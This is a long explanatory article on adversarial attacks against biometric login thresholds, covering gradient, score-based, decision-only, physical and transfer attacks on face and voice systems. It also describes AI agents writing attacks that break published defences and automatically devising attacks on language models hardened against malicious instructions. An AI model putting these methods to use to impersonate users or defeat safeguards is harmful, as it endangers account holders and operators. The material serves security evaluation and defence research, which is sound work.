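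Adding an "unknown" class does not by itself solve the problem. If its logit is fixed at 0, any logit that keeps growing along the ray eventually exceeds it. The same can happen to a trained extra class, because its logit also grows only linearly. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) solves this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the network's internal features, with positive weights. This logit grows faster than the others, and the paper proves that it exceeds them far along almost every ray.

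One test compared the new design with ordinary classifiers on random inputs scaled by 10,000, using a threshold that accepted 95 percent of genuine images. The ordinary classifiers accepted more than 99 percent of the scaled inputs, while the new design accepted none on any of five datasets. The new design helped less with realistic images from unfamiliar sources. When trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it still accepted 26 percent of these images, compared with 77 percent for ordinary training and 27.5 percent for a plain extra class.

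### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed this effect in practice before the theorem was proved. The researchers started with random images, made random changes and kept those that raised a classifier's confidence in a chosen class. A network for handwritten digits soon assigned 99.99 percent confidence to images that looked nothing like digits. For AlexNet, a classifier with 1,000 classes, static-like images reached at least 99 percent confidence in 45 classes. Images built from regular patterns were more effective overall, with a median confidence of 88 percent.

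Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier may give a class a much larger region than its training examples occupy, so an image can lie deep inside the region without resembling any of them. They warned that an attacker might use white noise to get past a face or voice recognition system without bystanders noticing. Retraining with such images as an additional class lowered the median confidence for AlexNet from 88 to 12 percent, but 15 rounds of retraining didn't protect the digit network.

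Newer networks have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a black image, changed one random pixel value at a time, and kept each change that increased the confidence score. With up to 50,000 queries per class, the attack fooled ResNet-50 for 96 percent of classes and ViT-B/16 for all of them. The median confidence was at least 98 percent, although fewer than 4 percent of the pixels had changed. After the networks were retrained with an extra class for such images, the attack still worked for 94 and 100 percent of classes, but with up to 150,000 queries.

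ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Rashid and colleagues observe that this keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1 as an input moves away from the training data. It can still get close enough to pass almost any practical cutoff. However, all of these networks classify objects or digits, and an attacker must at least be able to query the network and see its output scores.

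### Does this apply to template comparison?

A face recognition system that compares templates by cosine similarity is much safer against blind guesses than many of these classifiers. An attacker gains nothing by multiplying a vector by a positive number, because its angle to the template stays the same. With many dimensions, the cone of accepted vectors also covers only a tiny fraction of all directions.

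For a template of n numbers, the cosine with a random direction averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.044 when n is 512. At that size, the probability of reaching 0.3 is about 2 in a trillion, and the probability of reaching 0.7 is below 10^(−76). *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) reports a wider spread for comparisons between different people, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 on four standard face recognition models. Random vectors should therefore match less often than random people do, which is the opposite of the result for the face forest.

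*Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) assumes that an attacker who doesn't learn from earlier attempts matches a given user with a probability equal to the false match rate (FMR). This assumption seems to overestimate the attacker's chance of success for random vectors in a cosine system, but it would underestimate it by a factor of 26 for the face forest.

The calculation assumes that features can be negative as well as positive. If a developer rescales them all to between 0 and 1, every vector points into the same corner of the space. Two random vectors then have a cosine of about 0.75, so a cutoff of 0.7 could accept most random vectors. Zhao and colleagues tested only one cosine system, using simulated data with 50 features. It accepted almost no random vectors but had a higher EER than the classifiers.

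Random images are harder to predict because a feature extractor does not spread them evenly over all directions. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (*Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, 2021) found that unrecognisable images of different people form one cluster, whether the cause is blur, darkness or something covering the face. Chai, Ng and colleagues (*Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, 2023) describe the same cluster for very low-resolution images. The cluster lies away from recognisable faces, so a blurred image is unlikely to match a sharp enrolment photograph, but two bad images of different people can easily match each other. An account whose template comes from a bad photograph might therefore accept many unrecognisable images, which is a good reason to check image quality at enrolment.

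No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to feed random images to a modern template-based face system. Recent work on behavioural authentication also tends to focus on other attacks. *UserBoost* (2024), on smartwatch payments, still applies a threshold to a classifier's probability and considers only zero-effort impostors. *FingerSlid* (2025) tests replayed, imitated and captured signals against a system that recognises people by the vibrations of a sliding finger. *LABBA* (2026) considers replay, imitation and patterns generated to fall near the threshold.

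An acceptance region so small that random inputs almost never succeed still protects only against blind guessing. An attacker who can tell whether a change to the input raised its score can approach the template step by step.

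## Crossing the cutoff with access to the model

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the effects of many small changes to an image together, instead of testing them one at a time. Developers train a neural network by calculating how its error would change if each internal weight changed slightly, then adjusting all the weights together. An attacker can apply the same calculation to the input image to find how much the confidence score would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. A typical face recognition network takes a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 values, and a single pass forward and back through the network gives the gradient for all of them.

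The attacker moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats. The operator sees none of this, so a limit on login attempts has no effect until the attacker submits the finished input.

### The attacker's objective

Let p_t(x) be the confidence score for the target user t on an input x, and let X be the set of inputs the attacker is able to submit. The attacker wants to

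maximise p_t(x), subject to x being in X.

If the highest score in X is 0.93, the attacker can pass every cutoff up to 0.93 and none above it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to know the cutoff. For a system that compares templates, the attacker maximizes the cosine similarity between the target's template and F(x), where F is the feature extractor. An attacker who has F but not the template can approximate the template with F(photograph of the target).

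Much of the research on adversarial inputs studies an easier goal, causing any error at all. In face recognition, *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, or avoiding recognition as oneself, from impersonation. Someone who dodges at a login only locks themselves out. Dodging is also geometrically easier. With a cosine cutoff of 0.7, a dodger has to get more than about 46 degrees away from their own template in any direction, while an impersonator has to come within about 46 degrees of one particular template.

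An attacker can make the model choose the target's identity and still fail the cutoff. Suppose Ben wants to log in as Ana, and his face produces logits of 0 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 0 for Cleo. Raising Ana's logit to 2.1 makes Ana the top class, and many attacks stop there because the model now misclassifies the face. But Ana's probability is only 0.49, so Ben still fails a cutoff of 0.7. To pass, he has to raise Ana's logit to about 2.98.

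Attackers often increase the logit instead of the confidence score p, because p has a flat region where an optimiser can easily stall and the logit does not. With two classes, the slope of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.01 but only 2 × 10^(−9) at a logit of −20. *JMA A General Algorithm to Craft Nearly Optimal Targeted Adversarial Examples* describes the usual version of this attack for several classes, introduced by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which shrinks the gap between the largest logit and the target class's logit.

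### A linear example

The arithmetic is easiest for a linear model with two classes, whose logit is

z(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b.

The gradient is simply the list of weights, and it is the same everywhere. If the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, the best choice is to raise every feature with a positive weight by ε and lower every feature with a negative weight by ε. The logit then rises by

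ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|).

Suppose the absolute values of the weights sum to 100, and the attacker's own sample scores 0.01, a logit of −4.60. The table shows how far every feature has to move for the score to reach various cutoffs. The last column converts this distance to brightness levels for an image with 256 levels.

| Cutoff | Odds required | Rise in logit | Change per feature | Brightness levels |
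|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.60 | 0.046 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 5.44 | 0.054 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6.79 | 0.068 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.19 | 0.092 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 11.50 | 0.115 | 29 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.999 multiplies the required odds by 428, but the attacker only has to change each feature about twice as much. The required change per feature grows linearly with the logarithm of the odds, so each tenfold increase in the odds adds 0.023 to it.

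The ratio between the changes needed to reach a strict and a lenient cutoff depends on the impostor's starting score. An impostor who starts at 0.5 needs a change of 0.0085 to reach 0.7 and 0.069 to reach 0.999, which is eight times as much. One who starts at one in a million needs 0.147 to reach 0.7 and 0.207 to reach 0.999, which is 1.4 times as much. A strict cutoff therefore adds the most difficulty, proportionally, for people who happen to resemble the user, and an ordinary test of the false match rate (FMR) already covers them.

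Random noise of the same size would barely move the logit. If the model has 10,000 features with weights of plus or minus 0.01, changing each feature by 0.054 in a random direction typically moves the logit by about 0.05, because most of the changes cancel out. Choosing the directions from the gradient moves it by 5.4. A system that tolerates sensor noise well can therefore still be pushed past its cutoff by a deliberate change no larger than that noise.

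### Where networks differ

Some authentication systems are linear, including the linear support vector machines that Zhao and colleagues tested. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attacker has to recalculate it after each step. The table can therefore be wrong in either direction for a neural network. The logit may flatten out before it reaches the cutoff, which would make 0.999 much harder to reach than 0.7, or even impossible within the limits on the input. It may also steepen, which would make the last stretch easier than the first.

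The linear calculation is nevertheless a reasonable guide over short distances, since a ReLU network is affine within each of its regions. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* relies on networks being almost linear over somewhat larger distances too. It divides the model's confidence in each possible target class by the size of the corresponding gradient and attacks the most promising classes first. This made it five times faster than the best earlier attack, with a higher success rate. An intruder who would accept any account could choose one in a similar way, since the account with the highest initial score may not be the one that needs the smallest change to the input.

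Researchers disagree about why trained models are so easy to push across a boundary. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) argues against the popular view that adversarial inputs exist because many small changes add up in a nearly linear model. Whatever the explanation, an attacker needs only a useful gradient.

### The MaxConfidence attack

In *Evaluation methodology for attacks against confidence thresholding models*, Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot (2018) studied classifiers that refuse to answer when their confidence in every class is below a cutoff. An error below the cutoff does no harm, so tests that use ordinary attacks, which may stop at the first error, underestimate the danger. For example, a tester might see that a cutoff of 0.7 blocked many wrong answers with a confidence of 0.55 and conclude that the cutoff works, even though a few more steps of the attack might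 have pushed the same inputs past 0.7.

For each wrong class, the MaxConfidence attack looks for the input that makes the model most confident in that class, then keeps the input with the highest confidence overall. According to the *attacks module* documentation for CleverHans, a software library that includes the attack, this produces the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 0.5, provided the underlying optimiser finds the true maximum.

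The condition is needed because a class with more than half the total probability must be the top class. With a cutoff below 0.5, the model may still correctly classify the input that has the highest confidence in a wrong class. Suppose one input gives a wrong class 0.45 and the right class 0.55, while another gives the wrong class 0.40, the right class 0.35 and a third class 0.25. MaxConfidence picks the first, which the model classifies correctly, although the second would be misclassified and pass a cutoff of 0.38. At a login, the attacker has already claimed to be a particular user and only that user's score counts, so maximising that score is the best strategy at any cutoff.

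Goodfellow (2018) adds in *New CleverHans Feature* that knowing the cutoff can still help an attacker with many inputs and limited computing power. The attacker can stop working on an input once it passes and move on to the others.

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot plot the results as a success-failure curve, with one point for each threshold. The success rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly with confidence above the threshold. The failure rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it classifies wrongly with confidence above the threshold. A good system's curve is close to the top left corner, where success is high and failure is low. For a login, the success rate is the share of genuine users accepted, and the failure rate is the share of attacks that succeed.

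The ten genuine and ten impostor scores invented earlier can illustrate such a curve if we assume that they come from the linear model above and that each impostor can change every feature by 0.02. These changes add 2 to an impostor's logit and multiply the odds by 7.4, so a score of 0.41 becomes 0.84.

| Threshold | Genuine users accepted | Ordinary impostors accepted | Impostors accepted after optimisation |
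|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 30% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

After optimisation, half the impostors pass the 0.8 threshold that looked safe in the ordinary test, and at 0.9 the gate accepts impostors as often as it accepts genuine users. No threshold in the table separates the two groups, because the attack has moved the impostors' scores into the same range as the users'. On a success-failure curve, these points lie close to the diagonal.

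Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot found that simple defences did well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but not on the small colour photographs of CIFAR. They took this as another reason to stop using MNIST to judge resistance to adversarial inputs. Images of faces are much more like CIFAR photographs than they are like handwritten digits, so a good result on MNIST is poor evidence that a face login will resist such inputs.

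Goodfellow's report shows how much a curve depends on the effort behind the attack. He attacked an MNIST model that had some resistance to adversarial inputs, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack with 1,000 small steps produced a worse curve for the model than one with 40 larger steps. Combining the two with random noise made the attack slightly stronger, and starting it from several random points strengthened it further. The model was the same each time, so a tester who had stopped after 40 steps would have published a curve that overstated its robustness.

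### Carlini and Wagner's margin

Aiming beyond the boundary predates MaxConfidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), has a setting for how far the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit. CleverHans calls this setting "confidence". According to CleverHans, higher values require larger changes to the input but produce inputs that the model classifies more strongly as the target.

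In a softmax model, a logit margin of 0.85 guarantees a score of at least 0.7 with two classes but only 0.54 with three classes, one per user, because both other classes may trail by exactly 0.85. CleverHans sets the margin to 0 by default, so a tester who doesn't change it may get inputs that barely cross the decision boundary and score below any serious cutoff.

Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence inputs mainly to test whether an attack built for one model would also work on another. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) did the same with programs that detect manipulated images. Its attack continues until the model reports a chosen minimum confidence, and fails if it cannot reach that level. The researchers had first tried to control the attack's strength by adjusting the amount of distortion in the image, but more distortion did not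 reliably make the attack stronger. Researchers who train models to resist attack have also adopted high confidence as an aim. For example, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) tests its defence with an attack that directly maximises the confidence of wrong classes.

### Limits on a digital input

How much the attacker can change depends on how the input reaches the model. Most research requires the altered image to look almost the same as the original. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard limits as 8 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST.

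These limits make sense when a person will look at the image and must not notice the change, but nobody looks at the selfie in an automatic login. In the linear example, a change of 8 levels raises the score from 0.01 to only 0.19, so the gate would appear secure in a test at the standard limit. A change of 14 levels is enough to pass it. An attacker who supplies the whole file can make that change or a much larger one, or start from a picture of something else. The attacker is limited only by the valid range of pixel values and any checks the operator has added, such as a face detector or an image quality test.

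An attacker who can inject a file and has a good photograph of the target may not need optimisation, because they can submit the photograph. Optimisation matters more when no usable sample exists, as is common with gait or touch, or when the operator compares new samples with known photographs and rejects copies.

### Cameras, printers and eyeglass frames

An attacker who has to stand in front of a camera can't set each pixel, and their pattern must still work after a printer has changed its colours and the camera has recorded it from a slightly different angle under different light. If c is one combination of these conditions and c(x) is the resulting image, the attacker has to maximise the average of p_t(c(x)) over the conditions they expect.

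In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter used printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition models to which they had full access. They changed only the frames, which covered about 6.5 percent of the image. They optimised one pattern over several photographs of the wearer, favoured smooth colour transitions that a camera can capture, and penalised colours that their printer could not reproduce. They then printed the pattern, attached it to real glasses and photographed the wearers. One of the models classified a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 percent of his photographs, but success varied widely with the wearer and the target.

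Later work mostly tries to make the pattern the camera sees match the calculated one. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras, describes attacks that use grey patches and correct for printing and camera colours, and others that model how a sticker bends on the skin. Researchers have also moved to larger surfaces, such as fabric masks, because glasses leave so little area to change. According to *Adversarial Camouflage*, physical attacks still often require special equipment, a custom-made object or a separate optimisation for each person.

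An attacker can show a pattern on a phone screen instead of printing it. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, optimised patterns against three open face recognition models and then tested them on a commercial camera whose model they could not see. Five volunteers each tested five patterns per method, five times per pattern, on a phone held near the mouth. The best version caused the camera to report the wrong identity in 56 percent of trials, compared with 24 to 28 percent for three earlier methods. A black or white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face does not explain the result.

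This was a dodging test, and nobody gained access to another person's account. It shows that optimised patterns can still work when displayed on a real screen and captured by a real camera. Leonenkova and colleagues had expected the phone screen to make smoothing unnecessary, and designed one version without it. Against the real camera, the smoothed patterns succeeded 56 percent of the time and the unsmoothed ones 48 percent.

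An attacker can sometimes impersonate someone in front of a camera without a model. In *Ghost Attack* (October 2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka reported high impersonation rates with a sheet of glass and a tablet. The glass stands at an angle between the camera and the attacker and reflects the target's face from the tablet, so the camera records a mixture of the two faces. Their test covered 100 identities and five open face recognition models. It used photographs on a laptop screen in place of live attackers, though they argue that live people would not change their conclusions. They set the thresholds at a false match rate of 1 or 5 percent, which is 10,000 or 50,000 times the one in a million typical of high-security systems, so the results may not carry over to such a strict setting. They did not test a depth sensor like the one in Face ID.

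### How weak attacks create false assurance

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but testers may miss one if they stop too early or use the wrong method. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Defensive distillation was an early example. This training method had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then introduced three new attacks that each succeeded 100 percent of the time against networks with and without the defence, which showed that the 0.5 percent rate was due to the limitations of the older attacks.

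The most common reason for such mistakes, according to Carlini and colleagues, is that the defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a server rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before it computes the score. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded version unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero almost everywhere. A simple attack then never changes the image, and the tester reports a success rate of 0 percent. Because the rounded image is close to the original, an attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check the result against the real system.

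A tester who runs many attacks can still understate the risk by reporting only the strongest attack's success rate. Goodfellow gives an example with two inputs and two attacks, where the first attack fools the model only on the first input and the second only on the second. Each attack has a success rate of 50 percent, so the tester would report 50 percent, but an attacker who tries both attacks on each input succeeds every time. If 100 attacks each worked on a different one of 100 users, the tester would report a 1 percent success rate even though every account is vulnerable.

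Goodfellow recommends taking the best attack for each input before averaging across inputs, which he calls attack bundling. The attacker must try several attacks before committing to one. This is easy with a copy of the model, and a service that bans accounts for suspicious attempts would receive only the final input. Bundling is harder if the attacker learns the starting image only moments before the login. It is also harder if the model's output is partly random, although the attacker can average over repeated runs.

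Several checks help to expose a weak attack. More steps and more random starting points should not make it less successful, and random noise should not beat it. If an attack fails where inputs built for another model succeed, that also suggests a hidden gradient. A login system allows a particularly simple check because the tester already knows that it accepts some of the enrolled user's own samples. If the tester removes every limit on the size of the change, a sound attack should find an accepted input for nearly every user. If it still fails, the likely cause is the optimiser rather than the gate.

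### AI agents that write attacks

Adapting an attack to a particular defence used to require a specialist. AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can do this. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers, together with 24 cleaner versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within the standard limits. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy by more than half.

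The researchers had their agent work in four stages: run the defended model on an image, make the calculation differentiable so that gradients were available, try a single step along the gradient, and extend this to an attack with many steps. The best agent on real research code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. In one case the agent technically supplied a gradient, but it was just the sum of the input pixels and was useless for finding a direction. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

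The best success rate on real research code rose quickly, from 21 percent in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* to 37 percent in the final version. A combination of agents achieved the 37 percent and also broke 87 percent of the course exercises, while Claude Opus 4 reached 30 percent on the research code. More capable models have since replaced all of those tested, so agents can probably do much better than 37 percent now.

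A plain login classifier is also an easier target than most targets in the benchmark. The agents failed mainly at running unfamiliar code and recovering a gradient from it. A developer who trained a network in a standard framework already has working code that computes gradients, and an attacker who steals it can use an attack from a public library. But an impersonator has a harder goal, because the benchmark counts any misclassification, while an impersonator needs a high score for a particular user.

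By 2026, agents were also improving attack algorithms, at least for language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with more than 30 existing white-box methods and wrote, tested and revised new ones without human help. The best new attack succeeded in every test against a model trained to resist malicious instructions, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier automated method. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known techniques. The strongest tests also still involve people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) combined gradients, automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers to get past language model defences. *Claudini* argues that anyone who proposes a defence should at least test it against attacks that agents have developed in this way. For a login gate, such a test would now cost little compared with building the system, and it would be more informative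 than testing another million pairs of ordinary photographs.

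## Crossing the cutoff with scores or decisions alone

An attacker without a copy of the model can still submit inputs and learn from the answers. If the system returns a score, 50 to 100 queries can be enough to construct a voice or face that it accepts, without any recording or photograph of the target. If it returns only yes or no, the attacker learns very little from a few dozen attempts and has to do most of the work without querying the system.

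The baseline for judging an attack's query count is the number of attempts an impostor needs when trying one ordinary face or voice after another. On average, this is about 1/FMR, where FMR is the false match rate, so it takes 100 attempts at an FMR of 1 percent and a million at an FMR of one in a million. An attack that needs 2,000 queries is therefore far better than the baseline at a strict cutoff, but pointless at a lenient one unless it has some other advantage.

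### Climbing towards a higher score

The simplest way to use scores is hill climbing, which Gupta and colleagues used against image classifiers. The attacker makes a small random change to the input and keeps it if the score rises. A rise from 0.07 to 0.09 shows the attacker that the change helped, even though the system still refuses the input.

Hill climbing is slow because a random change to an image is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In a linear model with n input values, a random step raises the score on average about 0.4/√n times as much as a gradient step of the same length, even after the attacker discards the steps that lower it. For a face image with 37,632 values, the attacker needs almost 500 queries to match one gradient step.

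Attackers can do better by estimating the gradient from scores. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does this with FakeBob, an attack on speaker recognition. At each step, FakeBob makes 50 copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each and queries their scores. It averages the noise patterns, weighting each by its effect on the score, to estimate which direction of change raises the score. It then moves the recording slightly in that direction, keeping the total change small enough to sound faint.

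FakeBob also estimates the threshold, which the operator normally keeps secret. It starts with a rejected recording and sets a target slightly above its score, then optimises the recording until it reaches the target or is accepted. If the system still rejects the recording, FakeBob raises the target and continues. The score at the first acceptance is at or just above the threshold. In one test, the true threshold was 1.45 and the estimate was 1.47, and no estimate for that type of system was off by more than 0.03. An operator who returns scores therefore gains little by hiding the threshold.

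FakeBob succeeded in 99 percent of attempts against two types of open-source speaker verifier, averaging about 4,200 queries for one and 1,950 for the other. It also succeeded in all 100 attempts against Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese system, averaging about 2,500 queries. However, the open-source systems had lenient thresholds that accepted roughly 10 percent of impostors, so an ordinary impostor would need only about ten attempts. Talentedsoft accepted 0.15 percent, so an impostor would need about 670 attempts with different people's voices. FakeBob used more queries than blind guessing in both cases, but it needs only one starting voice, and the altered recordings still sound like that speaker. In a listening test, people matched the altered recordings to the original speaker about as often as they matched unaltered ones.

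A three-second recording contains about 48,000 values, and most ways of changing them have little effect on whose voice it seems to be. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore had the attacker, who never hears the victim, search over the inputs of a speech generator instead. They trained the generator to turn a speaker's template back into speech, so that a small change to the input predictably changes whose voice the output seems to be.

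In tests on five open speaker recognition models with 100 target recordings, the attack always succeeded at the equal error rate threshold. It needed about 300 queries on average, compared with 6,300 for a search over the raw recording. At a stricter threshold, it still always succeeded, with 800 queries compared with 13,600. With an ordinary text-to-speech generator instead, the attack succeeded only 73 percent of the time at the stricter threshold, because the generator's inputs did not correspond closely enough to what the recognition models measure.

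Hwang and colleagues also tested a version that uses only 50 queries and then produces a single recording. It succeeded against 62 to 92 percent of targets at the equal error rate threshold, but only 17 to 60 percent at the stricter one. They could not test a commercial service because the providers did not give permission, and none of the tested systems checked for a live speaker.

### Locating a hidden face from 100 scores

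In the 50-query attack, the attacker chooses every query in advance instead of climbing, then calculates the victim's template from the scores. The method comes from face recognition, where Sunpill Kim, Yong Kiam Tan and others published it in 2024. Their version almost always failed at strict thresholds, but in August 2026 Kim and colleagues presented an improved version that usually succeeds.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each template has three numbers. The hidden template is (0.48, 0.60, 0.64), and the attacker has three faces whose templates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The score is the cosine similarity, so the faces score 0.48, 0.60 and 0.64, which are the three numbers in the hidden template. Even the first two scores approximate the template closely enough to pass a cutoff of 0.7, because the vector (0.48, 0.60, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with it.

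A real template might have 512 numbers, so 100 scores leave most of it unknown. But real faces vary much more in some directions than in others, so an attacker who measures the 100 most informative directions can reconstruct the template with an average similarity of 0.64. If face templates were spread evenly over all directions, the best reconstruction from 100 scores would have a typical similarity of √(100/512), or 0.44.

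The attacker also does not know how the target system computes templates. Kim and colleagues rely on a similarity between well-trained face recognition models. If two faces have similar templates in one model, they usually have similar templates in another. The attacker can therefore calculate the victim's template in a public model, then use a second network, called an inverse model, to generate a face image with that template.

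The 2024 attack has three sources of error: the public model differs from the target, 100 scores leave part of the template unknown, and the generated image does not exactly match the intended template. Kim and colleagues removed these one at a time to see how much each mattered, using a cutoff set for an FMR of one in a million, which is a cosine of slightly more than 0.5. The original attack reached an average similarity of 0.33, and only about 0.2 percent of its images passed. The average rose to 0.46 with the attacker's own model as the target, then to 0.53 assuming a perfect inverse model, and then to 0.64 with the best 100 directions. With all three changes, more than 97 percent of images passed, so the strict cutoff had stopped the original attack only because of the attack's combined errors.

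To address the same errors, they choose query faces along the most informative directions and train a more accurate inverse model. They also score the query faces against one another on the target service to learn how its geometry differs from the public model's. This takes 4,950 comparisons, which the attacker needs to make only once and can make before choosing a victim. The figure of 100 queries per identity does not include these comparisons.

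The main test used Amazon Rekognition and 3,000 enrolled photographs from LFW, a standard collection of faces. The table shows the percentage of targets for which the service accepted the constructed face after 100 score queries per target.

| Method | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack, reproduced | 21.13 | 9.27 | 0.33 |
| Better queries and correction, old inverse model | 99.67 | 98.20 | 56.10 |
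| All improvements | 99.90 | 99.83 | 92.80 |

Amazon recommends a threshold of 99 for public safety uses. That threshold worked well against the 2024 attack but poorly against its successor, which succeeded for 95 and 97 percent of targets on two harder photo collections.

A high threshold forces the attacker to use more queries. At thresholds of 80 and 90, the success rate rose quickly and approached 100 percent with 60 queries. At 99, it stayed low until about 50 queries and then climbed steeply. Older score-based attacks do poorly with so few queries. Those that Kim and colleagues list were designed for 4,000 to 50,000 queries, and the best of those they tried with 100 succeeded about 1 percent of the time, even at a much more lenient FMR of 1 in 10,000.

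Results on open models varied more. At an FMR of one in a million, the attack succeeded for 32.63 percent of LFW targets on the model that differed most from the attacker's and for 89.27 percent on the most vulnerable one. On the more resistant model, tightening the FMR from one in 100,000 to one in a million cut the success rate of the 2024 attack from 64 percent to 0.6 percent and that of the new attack from 99.6 percent to 32.6 percent.

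Tightening the FMR also shut out genuine users. On AgeDB, which pairs photographs of the same person at different ages, the resistant model's acceptance of genuine pairs fell from 92 to 32 percent, while it still accepted 50 percent of the attack images. Most logins would have a more recent enrolment photograph, so the attacker's advantage would probably be smaller or reversed, as it was on LFW. The strict cutoff is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues set it from repeated samples of about 8.4 million pairs of different people, so at one in a million each sample has only about eight pairs above the cutoff. A few mislabelled photographs could have pushed it too high, which would make the test harder for both attackers and genuine users.

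A model trained to stay accurate at tighter thresholds was a far better defence than the strict cutoff. Its geometry differs strongly from that of public models, and when Kim and colleagues attacked it, they succeeded for only 0.13 percent of targets at an FMR of one in a million. Another model, trained to spread templates more evenly, reduced success to 41 percent. But the attacker used the same public model as before in both tests. A determined attacker would look for a closer match or train one, and the 0.13 percent result doesn't show how well the defence would resist that.

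The attack also needs scores against the victim's enrolled face, which a service's developer can see but an ordinary login user normally can't. Kim and colleagues submitted image files directly to the service and did not attack any real company's login, so their images never had to pass a camera or a liveness check. All the images passed Rekognition's face detector, but they looked little like their targets, and a person comparing the two would probably notice. Some still scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the target.

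### When the answer is only yes or no

A refusal gives an attacker almost no information. If the attacker tries a random face at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the answer is nearly always no, so it carries only about 0.0015 bits on average. Thirty such answers carry less than a twentieth of a bit. The attacker also cannot improve the face step by step, because a face that scores just below the cutoff gets the same refusal as one that scores far below it.

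Researchers have developed attacks that use only the system's decisions to search along the boundary between acceptance and refusal. The attacker starts with one accepted input and one refused input, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them to locate the boundary precisely. The attacker then makes small random changes near that point and uses the resulting decisions to work out which way the boundary faces. At a login, the difficulty is getting the first acceptance. An attacker who already has an input that the system accepts as the victim can log in with it, and boundary search would only help make that input less conspicuous.

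An attacker who has their own account can get around this. In *Brittle Features of Device Authentication* (2021), Garcia, Chhotaray and colleagues attacked three systems that recognise computers and other devices by the timing of their USB connection, their network packets or their Wi-Fi signals. The attacker owns one registered device and alters its signature until the system no longer recognises it. The signature has then crossed a boundary and may have entered another device's region, so the attacker tries it with other devices' names.

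The researchers compared a boundary search with a much simpler method that makes random changes of increasing size. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacker-victim pairs for which the attack succeeded within 100 queries, followed by the percentage within 500.

| System | Random changes | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|
| USB timing | 10 / 24 | 3 / 40 |
| Network packet timing | 12 / 24 | 0 / 6 |
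| Wi-Fi signals | 11 / 17 | 25 / 67 |

At most 1 percent of pairs produced a false match without alteration. Garcia and colleagues report that the attacks take 30 to 80 failed login attempts, but they exclude the queries used to tune them. The boundary search took 500 to 3,000 of these queries, compared with 5 to 20 for the random changes, the simpler method, which is therefore much more practical against a system that counts failures. The worst result, 67 percent, comes from a test with only four devices, where completely random signatures already succeeded for 25 percent of pairs.

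These systems are vulnerable partly because some of them divide the space of signatures among the registered devices, so leaving one device's region often means entering another's. A face system that compares templates has a small acceptance region around each template and mostly empty space between them, so an attacker who leaves their own region usually doesn't match anyone else's template.

A transfer attack needs no feedback from the real system. The attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, optimises an input against it and then submits that input to the real system. Chen and colleagues used this approach against Microsoft Azure's speaker identification, which returned a decision and one of three confidence levels instead of a score. They needed some recordings of each target speaker to build the substitute. Azure identified 26 percent of the attack recordings as the intended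 speaker, and 34 percent when they allowed louder noise.

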